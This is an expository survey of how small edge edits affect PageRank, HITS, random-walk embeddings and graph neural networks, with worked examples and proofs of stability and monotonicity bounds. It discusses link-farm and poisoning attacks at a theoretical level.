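# Small edits to a graph that change PageRank, random-walk embeddings and other global computations

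## Graphs, random walks and the three aims of an attacker

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges that join pairs of nodes. Web pages and their hyperlinks form a graph, as do people and their friendships, or research papers and their citations. Many programs use a whole graph to compute something about each node. PageRank gives each node a score, random-walk embeddings give it a position in space, and graph neural networks often predict a label for it, such as the topic of a paper. Because each result depends on edges elsewhere in the graph, someone who adds or removes a few edges can change the results at distant nodes. Website owners, spammers and fraudsters all have reasons to do this.

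### Graphs and random walks

A hyperlink is a directed edge, since the page it leads to need not link back. A friendship is usually an undirected edge, which runs both ways. If the nodes are numbered from 1 to n, the adjacency matrix A is an n × n table whose entry A_ij is 1 if an edge runs from node i to node j and 0 otherwise. In an undirected graph, A_ij and A_ji describe the same edge, so the table is symmetric. An edge flip adds or removes an edge, changing entries of A from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

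A random walker on the graph moves at each step along one of the edges leaving its current node, chosen with equal probability. The transition matrix P holds these probabilities, P_ij = A_ij / d_i, where d_i is the number of edges leaving node i (its out-degree, or simply its degree in an undirected graph). A flip changes more of P than of A. If a page with four links gains a fifth, the walker's chance of moving to each of the four pages already linked drops from 1/4 to 1/5.

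### PageRank

Google devised PageRank because a search query matched an immense number of pages containing nearly the same words, as Gleich recounts in *PageRank beyond the Web* (2014). The links between pages offered a way to tell the important ones from the rest. A page's PageRank is the long-run share of time that a random walker spends there if, at every step, it either follows a random outgoing edge or restarts at a random node. The chance of a restart is the reset probability ε, and the walker follows an edge with probability α = 1 − ε. Csáji, Jungers and Blondel (2009), in *PageRank Optimization by Edge Selection*, put the usual reset probability between 0.1 and 0.15. (Letters vary between papers, and in some of them α is the reset probability.)

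The scores satisfy the equation

π = αPᵀπ + εv

where π lists the PageRank of every node and v is the restart distribution, which gives the probability of restarting at each node, normally 1/n. Pᵀ is the transpose of P, and multiplying by it moves the walker's probabilities forward by one step. For a single node j the equation reads π_j = εv_j + α Σ π_i/d_i, where the sum runs over all nodes i that have an edge to j. So a node gets a small fixed amount, plus a share of the score of each node that links to it. The share is large if the linking node has a high score and few other links.

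The restarts ensure that the equation has exactly one solution, even though the unknown appears on both sides. A computer can find it by putting v into the right-hand side, then putting the result back in, and so on. Gleich shows that after k rounds the errors at all nodes add up to at most 2α^k.

Restarts also make PageRank depend on more than the number of edges a node has. On a connected undirected graph with m edges, a walker that never restarts spends a fraction d_i/(2m) of its time at node i, where d_i is the node's degree, so the score is proportional to the degree. When the walker restarts at a uniformly random node, no such simple formula holds in general.

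A search engine may need only the order of the nodes by score, where node i ranks below node j if π_i is smaller than π_j. An edit can change the scores without changing this order.

Personalized PageRank uses the same equation but changes v so that restarts go to one chosen node, or a chosen set of nodes, instead of all of them. The walker keeps returning to the chosen nodes, so the scores measure closeness to them. Gleich cites a group of biologists who sent the restarts to 34 proteins with known links to type 2 diabetes to find other genes related to the disease. *Efficient Algorithms for Personalized PageRank Computation* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives another interpretation of the score. If a walker starts at node s and stops with probability ε at each step, the Personalized PageRank of node t is the probability that the walker stops at t. The ordinary PageRank of t is the average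 of this probability over all n starting nodes.

Some nodes, like web pages without links, have no outgoing edges. The walker has nowhere to go from them, so whoever computes the scores must add a rule. The walker can jump according to v, jump according to some other fixed distribution, or stay put until the next restart, which amounts to giving the node an edge to itself (a self-loop). *The Power of Local Information in PageRank* (2016) points out that a self-loop multiplies the score of such a node by 1/ε, or about 6.7 at ε = 0.15, whereas adding edges from it to every node rescales all scores by one common factor. Yang and colleagues are therefore wrong about self-loops when they write that the usual remedies alter the scores slightly and leave the ranking the same.

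A graph of three pages shows the difference. Pages 1 and 2 link to each other, and page 1 also links to page 3, which has no outgoing links. If the walker jumps from page 3 to a page chosen uniformly at random, pages 2 and 3 tie for last place with a score of 0.30 each. If page 3 instead links to itself, it ranks first with 0.74. An attacker who removes a page's last outgoing link creates a page like page 3, and the effect on the ranking then depends on the rule for handling such pages, which is unrelated to the attack.

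### Embeddings and graph neural networks

A node embedding is a list of numbers for each node, learned so that nodes close in the graph get similar lists. *DeepWalk* (Perozzi, Al-Rfou and Skiena, 2014) learns these lists from random walks by a method from language modelling. The program starts a number of short walks at every node and treats each walk as a sentence and each node as a word. A window slides along each walk, and an algorithm named SkipGram adjusts the numbers of the node at the centre so that they better predict the other nodes in the window, regardless of their order. Nodes with similar surroundings end up with similar numbers, even if no edge joins them. Typical settings were 80 walks per node, a walk length of 40, a window of ten places to either side, and 128 numbers per node. Under certain assumptions, the training amounts to factorizing a matrix. *node2vec* (Grover and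 Leskovec, 2016) added two parameters that bias the walk. One controls how likely the walk is to step straight back to the node it came from, and the other controls how likely it is to move farther away. DeepWalk is the case with both set to 1. The embedding can serve as input to other programs, such as one that predicts which people know each other.

A graph neural network (GNN) computes a node's representation by repeatedly combining those of its neighbours. Each node starts with a list of features, such as the words that occur in a paper. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2017) described many existing models as variants of one procedure. In each round, a message function computes a message from each of a node's neighbours, and an update function combines the sum of these messages with the node's current representation. After the last round,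 another function turns the representations into an output. In that paper the output describes a whole molecule, while the attacks in most of the literature concern a label for each node. In the common graph convolutional network (GCN), each round, or layer, takes a weighted average over a node and its neighbours, multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights that all nodes share, and sets negative values to zero.

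### How a local edit reaches distant nodes

For PageRank the reach is visible if one writes the solution as a sum over walks of every length:

π = ε Σ α^k (Pᵀ)^k v, for k = 0, 1, 2, …

The term for k covers walks that have taken k steps since the last restart. The weights shrink by a factor of α per step. At α = 0.85 this is slow, so walks of ten or more steps still hold about a fifth of the total weight. An edit at one node redirects every walk that passes through it, which changes what reaches all the nodes further along.

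Four pages link in a ring, from A to B to C to D and back to A. By symmetry, each has a PageRank of 0.25. Now A adds a link to C. With ε = 0.15, the new scores are about 0.28 for A, 0.16 for B, 0.29 for C and 0.28 for D. B loses because A now splits its score between two links. D gains about 0.03 although none of its own links has changed, and A gains from its own edit because D links to it.

Small edits can also affect distant nodes in random-walk embeddings. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*, observe that flipping even a few edges changes the set of possible walks, and therefore the training data. A window of ten places on either side pairs nodes up to ten steps apart, so a new edge can create pairs of nodes that are both several steps from it. Training can then spread the change further, because it fits the embeddings of all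 nodes jointly, though the effect on a distant node may be very small. But Perozzi and colleagues had pointed out that, because the walks are short, the program can update the embedding after a small change using new walks from the affected region alone.

A GNN with k layers has a sharper limit, because information travels at most k edges. In a trained two-layer network, an edit does not affect nodes more than two edges away. Within that range, *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2018) relates random walks to influence, measured by how strongly the input features of node y affect the final representation of node x. For a k-layer GCN that uses plain averages, the paper proves that y's share of the influence on x equals, in expectation, the probability that a k-step random walk from x ends at y. The proof makes the simplifying assumption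 that every path through the network is active with the same probability, but the paper's plots of trained networks looked close to the prediction. Two or three steps can cover much of a densely connected core but almost nothing in a sparse fringe. The limit on distance disappears if the operator retrains the model on the edited graph, since the shared weights may then change for every node.

### What an attacker can do and know

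Most of the attacks that Jin, Li and colleagues catalogued in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) add or delete edges. The attacker's budget Δ is the maximum number of these additions and deletions. For an undirected graph whose adjacency matrix is A before the attack and A′ after it, this means Σ |A_ij − A′_ij| ≤ Δ, where the sum counts each pair of nodes once. Some attackers may also edit node features, and Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann count those edits against the same budget in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (2018). They doubted that a small budget alone keeps an attack unnoticed, so they also required the degree distribution to stay similar to the original.

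Other attackers add new nodes instead of altering existing ones. This suits a spammer, who can open fake accounts more easily than alter a stranger's friendships. Sybil nodes are fake nodes that one party creates to add edges from them, and link farms apply the same idea to web pages. Counting flips is not enough to limit these attacks. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) sets separate limits on the number of new nodes, the edges of each new node and the features. It then uses a single new node.

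Attacks also differ in which edges the attacker may change, since five flips anywhere in a graph give an attacker more options than five flips on their own pages. Csáji and colleagues study a website owner who controls a fixed set of links, by editing a site, buying advertisements or making alliances with other sites, and cannot change any others. Zügner and colleagues instead name a set of attacker nodes and require every changed edge to touch one of them. The attack is direct if the target is itself the attacker node, and an influencer attack if the target is outside the set, as when a fraudster hijacks a few accounts to change the prediction for another account.

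A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the model, including its learned weights. Few real attackers have that knowledge, but the assumption is useful for finding the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the model's internals and may only be able to submit inputs and look at the outputs, often a limited number of times. In the review by Jin and colleagues, though, the black-box attacker can still see the whole graph and all node features. A gray-box attacker has the training data but not the model, so they train a surrogate, a simpler model or loss to optimize in place of the real one, and hope that the edits work on both. PageRank's formula is public, so an outsider is more likely to lack knowledge of the rest of the graph.

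The attacker's last choice is when to edit the graph. In an evasion attack, the attacker edits the graph that an already trained model uses to make predictions. In a poisoning attack, the edits come before training, so the model learns from the altered graph. Poisoning is harder to plan because it nests one optimization inside another. The attacker looks for the most damaging graph, but the damage from each candidate depends on the weights that training on it would produce. Zügner and colleagues considered poisoning more realistic for node labels, since training and prediction usually share one graph and editing it calls for retraining. Attacks on random-walk embeddings involve the same nested optimization, because the embeddings are trained on the edited graph. PageRank has no training stage, so its operator only has to compute new scores.

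### Three aims

Attackers who edit a graph may want any of three things:

- They may want to change an order, by moving a node up or down in a ranking.
- They may want to lower accuracy, by making a model predict wrong labels or wrong links.
- They may want to change some other output, such as the probabilities behind the predictions, while the predictions themselves stay the same.

Each aim needs its own measure of success. For a ranking, one measure is rank demotion, the number of places a target node falls after the edit. For labels, it is often the classification margin, the probability a model gives the true class minus the highest probability it gives any other class. A node with a negative margin is misclassified. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, use the margin to choose test targets, because nodes with a small margin are easier to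 push into the wrong class.

The margin also shows how a model's output can change while its prediction stays the same. Suppose a model with two classes gives a node's true class a probability of 0.95 before an edit and 0.55 after it. The margin drops from 0.90 to 0.10, but the predicted label is the same, so accuracy does not change. An attacker who wants wrong labels has to push the margin below zero, while one who wants the predictions to stay fixed must keep it above zero at every node. Neither limit matters to an attacker who targets a ranking. A tiny change can swap two nodes with almost equal scores, while a node far ahead of the others can lose much of its score and stay first.

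Researchers have made similar distinctions under other names. *Data Poisoning Attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods* (2018) separates integrity attacks, which raise or lower the similarity score of one pair of nodes, from availability attacks, which reduce the quality of predictions over a set of pairs. An integrity attack might make a friendship between two particular people look more likely, which could move one of them up the other's list of suggested friends. The common division into targeted and untargeted attacks is based on how many nodes the attacker wants to affect, and does little to identify which output the attacker wants to change.

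## Theory: how far a few edits can move PageRank scores

PageRank scores add up to 1, so an edit to the links can only move score from some pages to others. A natural measure of the effect is the total change Σ|π̃_j − π_j|, where π_j is page j's score before the edit and π̃_j is its score after. The total is 0 if no score changes and is at most 2, because the losses and the gains each add up to at most 1.

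Ng, Zheng and Jordan (2001), in *Link Analysis, Eigenvectors and Stability*, proved a limit on this total. If the pages in a set C change their outgoing links in any way at all, then

Σ|π̃_j − π_j| ≤ (2/ε) π_C

where π_C is the PageRank that the pages in C held together before the edit. With ε = 0.15, pages that hold 0.1% of all PageRank can shift at most 2 × 0.001/0.15 = 0.0133 in total. Since gains equal losses, no page can gain more than half of that. This is score stability, which is weaker than rank stability, since a small total change may still alter the order of the pages.

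A page counts as edited only if its outgoing links change. A new link from page i to page j therefore edits only page i, however important page j is. In an undirected graph, adding or removing an edge edits the nodes at both ends.

### A proof with two walkers

In the proof, two walkers move through the graph together, one along the old links and the other along the new ones. The proof puts an upper bound on how often they can be on different pages.

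1. Both walkers start on the same page, chosen with the probabilities in π. At each step they restart together with probability ε and land on the same random page.
2. If they do not restart, and they are together on a page outside C, they follow the same link. In every other case each walker picks a link independently. Seen alone, each one is still an ordinary PageRank walker on its own graph, so their long-run shares of time are π and π̃.
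3. Let d_t be the probability that the walkers are on different pages after t steps. They can be apart after the next step only if they do not restart and are either apart already or together on a page in C. The walker on the old graph started from π, so it is in C with probability π_C at every step. Therefore d_{t+1} ≤ α(d_t + π_C).
4. Since d_0 = 0, applying this repeatedly gives d_t ≤ π_C(α + α² + …) = απ_C/ε, which is less than π_C/ε. If two walkers are on different pages with probability d, their probabilities of being at each page differ by at most 2d in total. This gives the bound.

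A companion paper, *Stable Algorithms for Link Analysis* (2001), explains the idea more simply. A walk lasts about 1/ε steps between restarts, or 6.7 steps at ε = 0.15. If it reaches no edited page in that time, it behaves the same on both graphs, and the chance of reaching one is at most π_C/ε.

### Counting the changed links

Ng and colleagues drop a factor of α in the last step. Bianchini, Gori and Scarselli (2005), in *Inside PageRank*, keep it, which lowers the 0.0133 above to 0.0113. They also take into account how much of its links each page changes:

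Σ|π̃_j − π_j| ≤ (α/ε) Σ c_p π_p

The sum runs over the edited pages, and c_p is the sum of the absolute changes in page p's row of P. A page that replaces all its links has c_p = 2. Nielsen's *How changing the structure of the web changes PageRank* gives c_p = 2 max(m, n)/max(l, l′) for a page that removes m links and adds n, where l and l′ are its numbers of links before and after the edit. For example, if a page with 49 links and a PageRank of 0.001 adds a fiftieth link, the total change in PageRank scores is at most 0.00023, about a sixtieth of what the original bound allows.

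Nielsen's proof needs no walkers. Subtracting the old PageRank equation from the new one gives

π̃ − π = αP̃ᵀ(π̃ − π) + α(P̃ − P)ᵀπ

where P̃ is the new transition matrix. Multiplying by P̃ᵀ never increases the sum of absolute values. If T is the total change, then T ≤ αT + αΣc_pπ_p, and rearranging gives the bound. The restart distribution v cancels in the subtraction, so the result holds for any choice of restarts.

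If the random walk leaves a page with no outgoing links by jumping to a uniformly random page, adding the first such link moves almost all the probability in that page's row of the transition matrix, so c_p is close to 2.

These bounds are useful mainly because of the weights π_p. Ipsen and Wills, in *Analysis of Google's PageRank* (2005), give a version without them, in which the total change is at most α/ε times the largest change in any row. *Finding Koopman Invariant Subspaces via Personalized PageRank* (2026) uses a similar bound. When one page replaces all its links, the unweighted bound is 11.3, although the total change can never exceed 2. Even the weighted bound rules nothing out once the edited pages hold about 18% of all PageRank, because it then reaches 2.

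A change that is small in total can also be large for a single page. If a spammer owns 1,000 pages whose only link goes to one target, restarts alone give each page a score of ε/n, so the target receives at least 1,000 × αε/n from them. At ε = 0.15 that is about 127 times the average score of 1/n, but only about 0.0001 of the total score on a graph of a million pages. Bianchini and colleagues prove that the benefit grows at least in proportion to the number of promoting pages, however those pages link to one another, as long as each also links to the target and the number of links per page stays limited. They note that this makes the method hard to detect.

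### The exact change when one page edits its links

An exact formula gives the effect of changing the links on a single page u. Let δ be the change in u's row of P. If u had four links and adds a fifth, δ is 1/5 at the new destination and −1/20 at each of the old ones, so its entries add up to 0. Let R = (I − αP)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. The entry R_ij is the expected number of times a walker starting at page i visits page j before the next restart. Let e_u be the vector with a 1 at u and 0 elsewhere.

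The old scores satisfy πᵀ(I − αP) = εvᵀ, and the new ones satisfy π̃ᵀ(I − αP − αe_uδᵀ) = εvᵀ. Subtracting and then multiplying by R gives

π̃ᵀ = πᵀ + απ̃_u δᵀR

This is a special case of an identity that Ipsen and Wills state for any change to the matrix. *Tie-decay networks in continuous time and eigenvector-based centralities* (2018) derives it for a network in which a new interaction changes one node's outgoing edges. The right side still contains the unknown new score π̃_u. The entry for u itself reads π̃_u = π_u + απ̃_u δᵀRe_u, so π̃_u = π_u/(1 − αδᵀRe_u). Substituting this gives

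π̃ᵀ = πᵀ + απ_u δᵀR / (1 − αδᵀRe_u)

The vector δᵀR measures how later visits differ when the walker leaves u by the new links instead of the old ones. It does not depend on how often the walker reaches u. That frequency, π_u, multiplies the vector to give the change in scores, so editing the links on a rarely visited page changes PageRank little.

The denominator accounts for walkers that return to u. A page's own links affect only how often a walker returns before the next restart, not whether it reaches the page in the first place. Once a walker reaches the page, the expected number of visits before the next restart, including the first, is between 1 and 1/ε. Editing a page's own links can therefore multiply its score by at most 1/ε, or about 6.7 when ε = 0.15.

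In a graph of three pages, A and B link to each other, and C links to A. With ε = 0.15, A scores 0.486, B scores 0.464 and C scores 0.05. The edit moves C's link from A to B. A walker who starts at A makes on average 3.60 visits to A and 3.06 to B before restarting, and for a walker who starts at B the numbers are reversed. So δᵀR is −0.54 at A, 0.54 at B and 0 at C. The denominator is 1 because no link leads to C. Multiplying by απ_C = 0.0425 gives a shift of 0.023, so A and B swap scores, and an edit to the lowest-scoring page has reversed the order of the other two. The total change is 0.046, while the bound of Ng and colleagues is 0.05 × 2/0.15 = 0.667.

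The bound is more than 14 times too high here because the two walkers divide their time in almost the same way, even after C's edit separates them. Once separated, both alternate between A and B, with one at A whenever the other is at B, until the next restart.

Bianchini and colleagues also give a three-page graph in which the change equals their bound. A and B each link only to themselves, and C links to A. The scores are 0.617 for A, 0.333 for B and 0.05 for C. If C moves its link to B, A and B swap scores again, but this time the total change is 0.567, which is 2α/ε times C's score. In this graph, a walker who reaches A or B stays there until the next restart, so nothing reduces the difference.

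An edit therefore changes PageRank scores more if it sends walkers into a part of the graph that they rarely leave before restarting. Como and Fagnani account for this in *Robustness of large-scale stochastic matrices to localized perturbations* (2013), which includes PageRank manipulation among its applications. Their bound depends on the mixing time, roughly the number of steps before a walker's position no longer depends on where it started. It also depends on how likely the walker is to enter and leave the edited nodes, as *Disabling External Influence in Social Networks via Edge Recommendation* (2017) explains.

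### HITS, a ranking method without restarts

HITS, a link-based ranking method that Jon Kleinberg published in 1998, has no such guarantee. It gives each page an authority score, which is high if good hubs link to the page, and a hub score, which is high if the page links to good authorities. The authority scores form the principal eigenvector of AᵀA, where A is the adjacency matrix. An eigenvector is a vector that a matrix scales without changing its direction. The scaling factor is its eigenvalue, and the principal eigenvector is the one with the largest eigenvalue.

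Ng and colleagues showed that the stability of HITS depends on the eigengap, the difference between the two largest eigenvalues. If the gap is large, changing a few links on one page moves the authority scores only slightly. The required gap can be large even for a single edit. Suppose no page has more than 20 links, and one page adds or removes one link. The theorem guarantees that the vector of authority scores (scaled to length 1) moves by at most 0.1 only if the gap is more than about 410.

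If the gap is small, a change to AᵀA of about the same size as the gap can replace the principal eigenvector with a completely different one. The proof raises the second-largest eigenvalue until it exceeds the largest. It does not show that an attacker could produce this change by editing links, but the paper's examples with real links show large jumps.

In one of them, 100 pages link to Al Gore's website and 103 others link to George W. Bush's. HITS gives all the authority to Bush's site, because the largest eigenvalue is 103 and its eigenvector is nonzero only for that site. If five new pages link to both sites, the authority scores become about 0.80 for Bush's and 0.60 for Gore's.

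In another example, 20 pages link to a page a, while a page h links to 20 other pages. Each group has a largest eigenvalue of 20. A single new link from h to a joins the groups and raises the eigenvalue to 25. If the strongest group elsewhere in the graph has an eigenvalue between 20 and 25, that link moves all authority from that group to the newly joined one. This cannot happen with PageRank, because restarts give every page a score of at least ε/n.

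Ng and colleagues also tested the role of restarts by adding them to HITS. In their Randomized HITS, a walker alternates between following links forwards and backwards, and sometimes restarts at a random page. Because of these restarts, the argument with two walkers also applies to this method.

### Deleting papers at random

To compare the methods on real data, Ng and colleagues used the machine learning papers in Cora, a database of computer science papers and their citations. They ran five trials, each time deleting a random 30% of these papers and recomputing both rankings.

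Under HITS, the paper originally ranked fifth fell to 171st, 119th and 99th in three of the runs, and another rose from 2060th to first or second. Under PageRank with ε = 0.2, none of the original top ten moved more than three places. A similar test used artificial intelligence papers, excluding those on genetic algorithms. Under HITS, a book by Judea Pearl fell from 8th to about 460th in three of five runs, while the largest fall in PageRank's top ten was from 10th to 14th.

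Results for web pages were less clear-cut. The companion paper ran five trials for each of 50 search queries, each time deleting 20% of the initial search results before building the graph around the rest. At least eight of the top ten pages fell below 20th place in 49 of the 250 trials under HITS and in only 4 under PageRank, but PageRank was more likely than HITS to drop at least one page that far. On average, 21% of the top ten fell below 20th place under HITS, and 17% under PageRank with ε = 0.2. The PageRank figure rose to 20.5% when ε was 0.02, as expected from a bound that grows as restarts become rarer.

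The 2/ε bound does not explain the good results on Cora. Random deletion removes about 30% of the total score on average, and papers that cited the deleted ones also lose outgoing links. With ε = 0.2, the bound would be above 3, which is too large to rule out any change in the scores.

A more likely explanation is that the deletions were random. A paper with many citations loses about 30% of them, and so do its rivals, so their order hardly changes. An adversary would remove citations to one paper but not its rivals, or add citations to a rival. Five random draws are very unlikely to include such a pattern. The test therefore gives some evidence about how rankings change when a search engine misses pages by accident, but very little about how they change when someone edits its data on purpose.

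### Personalized PageRank

The same bounds hold for Personalized PageRank, with personalized scores on the right-hand side, because the restart distribution cancels in Nielsen's proof. However, they give a weaker guarantee there. When all restarts go to one source node, that node has a score of at least ε, no matter how large the graph is. If the source replaces all its links, even the sharper bound allows a total change of at least 2α, or 1.7 out of a possible 2. Nodes close to the source can also have high scores, so an edit there may change the scores far more than it would for ordinary PageRank.

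Research on privacy has produced more specific limits. An algorithm is differentially private for edges if adding or removing any one edge changes the probability of any output by at most a fixed factor. A common way to achieve this is to add random noise in proportion to the output's sensitivity, the largest total change that one edge can cause. Researchers who want to hide an edge therefore need to know how much one edge can change the output, as do those who want to limit an attacker.

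*Differentially Private Graph Learning via Sensitivity-Bounded Personalized PageRank* (Epasto, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2022) bounds this sensitivity for undirected graphs in which every node has at least D edges. The paper's walker stays put half the time. For a walker who always moves, its result implies that one edge changes the scores by at most 4α/(εD) in total, or 4α/(εD²) if the edge does not touch the source. At ε = 0.15 and D = 100, these limits are 0.23 and 0.0023.

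The extra factor of D arises because an edit at any node other than the source affects few walks. Such a node gets its whole score through its edges, and a neighbour with at least D edges sends at most 1/D of its own score along each one, so the node's score is at most 1/D of the total.

Epasto and colleagues show that the dependence on D cannot be improved. In their example, D + 1 nodes all link to each other, and the walker restarts with probability 2/3 (again after conversion). Removing the edge between the source and a node x lowers x's score from 1/(3D + 1) to 1/(9D + 6). With D = 100, x loses only 0.002, but it previously had the same score as 99 other nodes and now has about a third of theirs. Removing an edge between x and a node other than the source lowers x's score only to 1/(3D + 2).

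These limits are useless for nodes with one or two edges, which real graphs usually contain. Epasto and colleagues therefore use a modified algorithm that computes scores by pushing probability along edges in rounds and caps the total that can flow along any one edge. Changing one edge then changes the output by at most a chosen number σ, on every graph. By the triangle inequality, k edge flips change it by at most kσ, whoever makes them. Of the two variants, the one they used in their experiments does not cap the source's own edges, so its guarantee covers only changes to other edges.

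The cap can distort the scores of nodes with few edges, but it never takes effect if every node has enough edges for the chosen σ. Wei, Chien and Li (2024), in *Differentially Private Graph Diffusion with Applications in Personalized PageRanks*, also found that edits at low-degree nodes cause the greatest distortion. They limit each node's value in proportion to its degree at every step and add noise during the computation. In their experiments, this gave better rankings than adding noise only to the final scores, especially under strict privacy requirements.

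## Theory: when the order changes although the scores barely move

The 2/ε bound limits how much an edit can change the scores, but a search engine that sorts pages by score depends on their order. Suppose page i's score exceeds page j's by g. For j to overtake i, the fall in i's score and the rise in j's must add up to more than g, so the total change in all scores must also exceed g. At ε = 0.15, for example, the bound for edits to pages that together hold 0.1% of all PageRank is 0.0133, so such edits cannot reverse the order of two pages whose scores differ by more than that.

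Few pages have scores that far apart. The scores add up to 1, so fewer than 75 pages can score above 0.0133, however large the graph is. Any two of the other pages have scores too close for this argument to guarantee that their order stays the same.

### Ranking distance and rank stability

Lempel and Moran (2004), in *Rank-Stability and Rank-Similarity of Link-Based Web Ranking Algorithms in Authority-Connected Graphs*, use a measure of how much of an order changes. The ranking distance between two lists of scores for the same N nodes is

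d_r = (number of node pairs whose order reverses) / N²

In their example, four nodes have scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8 in one list and 2, 9, 5 and 3 in the other. The last three nodes reverse their order, so three pairs are reversed and the distance is 3/16. There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs in all, so even a complete reversal gives a distance just below 1/2. A pair counts only if one node is strictly ahead in the first list and strictly behind in the second, so a page that moves ahead of a thousand pages it was tied with adds nothing to the distance.

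An algorithm is rank stable on a class of graphs if, for every fixed number k, the largest ranking distance that k edge changes can cause tends to zero as the graphs grow. Ranking pages by their number of incoming links is rank stable. If k links change, at most k of the N pages have a new count, so at most kN pairs can reverse, and kN/N² = k/N tends to zero as N grows.

Rank stability does not guarantee that any particular node keeps its place. Moving one node from first place to last reverses only N − 1 pairs, a share of all pairs that approaches zero as N grows. An attacker could therefore push a single target to the bottom of the ranking even when the algorithm is rank-stable.

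### One link that reverses half of all pairs

Lempel and Moran proved that PageRank is not rank stable, even on graphs about a single topic. Two pages are co-cited if some third page links to both, which suggests that they share a topic. Lempel and Moran treat a graph as single-topic, or "authority connected", if a chain of co-cited pairs joins any two pages that have incoming links. Without this restriction, a proof of instability could rely on comparing pages about unrelated subjects.

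Their graph has two groups of n pages, a_1 to a_n and b_1 to b_n. Page h_a links to every page in the first group, and page h_b links to every page in the second. Page x_a links to h_a, page x_b links to h_b, and page y can link to either h_a or h_b. A central page c links to all the others, and they all link back to it, which makes the graph single-topic.

At first y links to h_a. The pages x_a, x_b and y receive links only from c, so they have the same score t, which is the lowest in the graph. Each of them has two outgoing links and passes αt/2 along each. The scores of the two hubs are therefore

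h_a: t + αt/2 + αt/2 = t(1 + α)

h_b: t + αt/2 = t(1 + α/2)

Each hub divides its score among n + 1 links, so every a page leads every b page by α²t/(2(n + 1)). Removing y's link to h_a and adding one to h_b swaps the two groups' scores, so every b page leads every a page. This reverses n² pairs in a graph of 2n + 6 nodes. As n grows, the share of pairs reversed approaches half, and the ranking distance, n²/(2n + 6)², approaches 1/4.

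With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.15, the edit reverses the order of a million pairs of pages but changes the scores by only about 0.0004 in total. Before the edit, each *a* page scored about 0.04% higher than each *b* page. As n grows, this lead shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the number of reversed pairs grows in proportion to n². Score stability limits the total change in scores, but when so many pages are nearly tied, a very small total change is enough to reverse their order.

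HITS is not rank stable on single-topic graphs either. In Lempel and Moran's example, two pages move their links from one end of a chain of authorities to the other, and the ranking of the whole chain reverses.

Lempel and Moran's examples exchange the upper and lower halves of the ranking, which they argue any reasonable measure would count as a large change. This is their reply to the possible objection that ranking distance gives every pair the same weight, although users look only at the top of a list. They accept that the examples are worst cases and may not represent a typical part of the web.

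Near-ties can also make scores unstable if the scores depend on an order. Betweenness, for example, depends on which paths are shortest, since it measures how many shortest paths between other nodes pass through a given node. Segarra and Ribeiro (2014), in *Stability and Continuity of Centrality Measures in Weighted Graphs*, give an example with two equally short routes, where an arbitrarily small change in some edge lengths lowers a node's betweenness from 9 to 0. They call a measure stable if a node's score changes by at most a constant times the total change in edge weights. The total weight of a node's edges, closeness and eigenvector centrality are stable in this sense, but betweenness is not. The definition compares graphs with the same edges and different weights, so it does not directly cover edge flips.

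### Adding a link to a directed graph

Chien, Dwork and colleagues (2004) proved in *Link Evolution* that adding a link to a directed graph always raises the PageRank of the page it points to (score monotonicity), and that every page that ranked below that page stays below it (rank monotonicity). They had Braess's paradox in mind, in which adding a road to a network can slow down all its traffic, and asked whether a new link could similarly harm the page it points to.

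The exact formula for a change to one page's links gives a short proof of the first result. If page u adds a link to page j, then

π̃_j − π_j = απ̃_u Σ δ_k R_kj

where, as before, δ_k is the change in the probability of moving from u to k, and R_kj is the expected number of visits to j from k before the next restart. A walker who starts at j visits it more often than one who starts anywhere else and may never reach it, so R_jj is larger than every other R_kj. The new link moves probability from other pages to j, which means that it replaces smaller values of R with the largest one. The sum is therefore positive.

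For the second result, Chien and colleagues compare trips between two pages. Let F(j, k) be the probability that a walker who starts at j reaches k before returning to j. In the long run the walker travels from j to k as often as from k to j, so π_j F(j, k) = π_k F(k, j). Page j therefore ranks above k exactly when F(j, k) is smaller than F(k, j). A walker who follows the new link lands on j. If the walker set out from j, it has returned without reaching k, and if it set out from k, it has reached j. The new link therefore cannot raise F(j, k) or lower F(k, j), so if j ranked above k before the link was added, it still does afterward.

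Spammers therefore never lower their own page's PageRank or position by adding links to it. Someone who wants a page to fall has to remove links to it or add links that raise competing pages.

### Adding an edge to an undirected graph

A new edge in an undirected graph runs both ways, so each endpoint receives score from the other but also passes some of its own score back. *Monotonicity in Undirected Networks* (Boldi, Furia and Vigna, 2022) proves that score monotonicity and rank monotonicity can both fail for PageRank on such graphs. In a social network, a new friendship can lower a person's score and let others overtake them in the ranking.

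Their conference paper, *Spectral Rank Monotonicity on Undirected Networks* (2022), has an example with two groups, in which everyone is friends with everyone else in the same group. Let each group have 100 members. A chain of friendships connects u, in the first group, to v, in the second, through two outsiders, p and q. Another outsider, r, has only two friends, u and s. Now s becomes friends with w, another member of the second group.

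With ε = 0.15, the score of s falls from 0.34 to 0.28 times the average, while the score of w rises from 1.01 to 1.13 times. Before the edit, s had only one friend, so a walker who left s without restarting always went to r, and came straight back half the time. After the edit, half of these walkers go to w instead. Since w has 100 friends, a walker there returns to s only one time in 100. As a result, s passes 0.12 times the average score to w and gets back only 0.01 times the average.

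The edit also moves s below p. Before it, p scored 0.279 times the average, less than s. Afterwards, p scores 0.2787 times the average and s scores 0.2780, so s falls from 202nd place among the 204 people to a tie for last.

Such an example exists for any reset probability if the groups are large enough. However, for any given connected graph, both kinds of monotonicity hold if the reset probability is low enough, because the scores then approach the nodes' shares of all edges. The less important endpoint loses in the example above, but Boldi and colleagues also constructed graphs in which the more important one loses, so knowing which of two people ranks higher is not enough to predict who will lose from their friendship.

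The 2022 work left open whether both endpoints could lose at once. Boldi, D'Ascenzo and colleagues proved in *Semi-Monotonicity for Spectral Centrality Measures* (2026) that they cannot. In a connected undirected graph, a new edge always raises the PageRank of at least one endpoint. At least one endpoint also still outranks every non-endpoint node that it outranked before.

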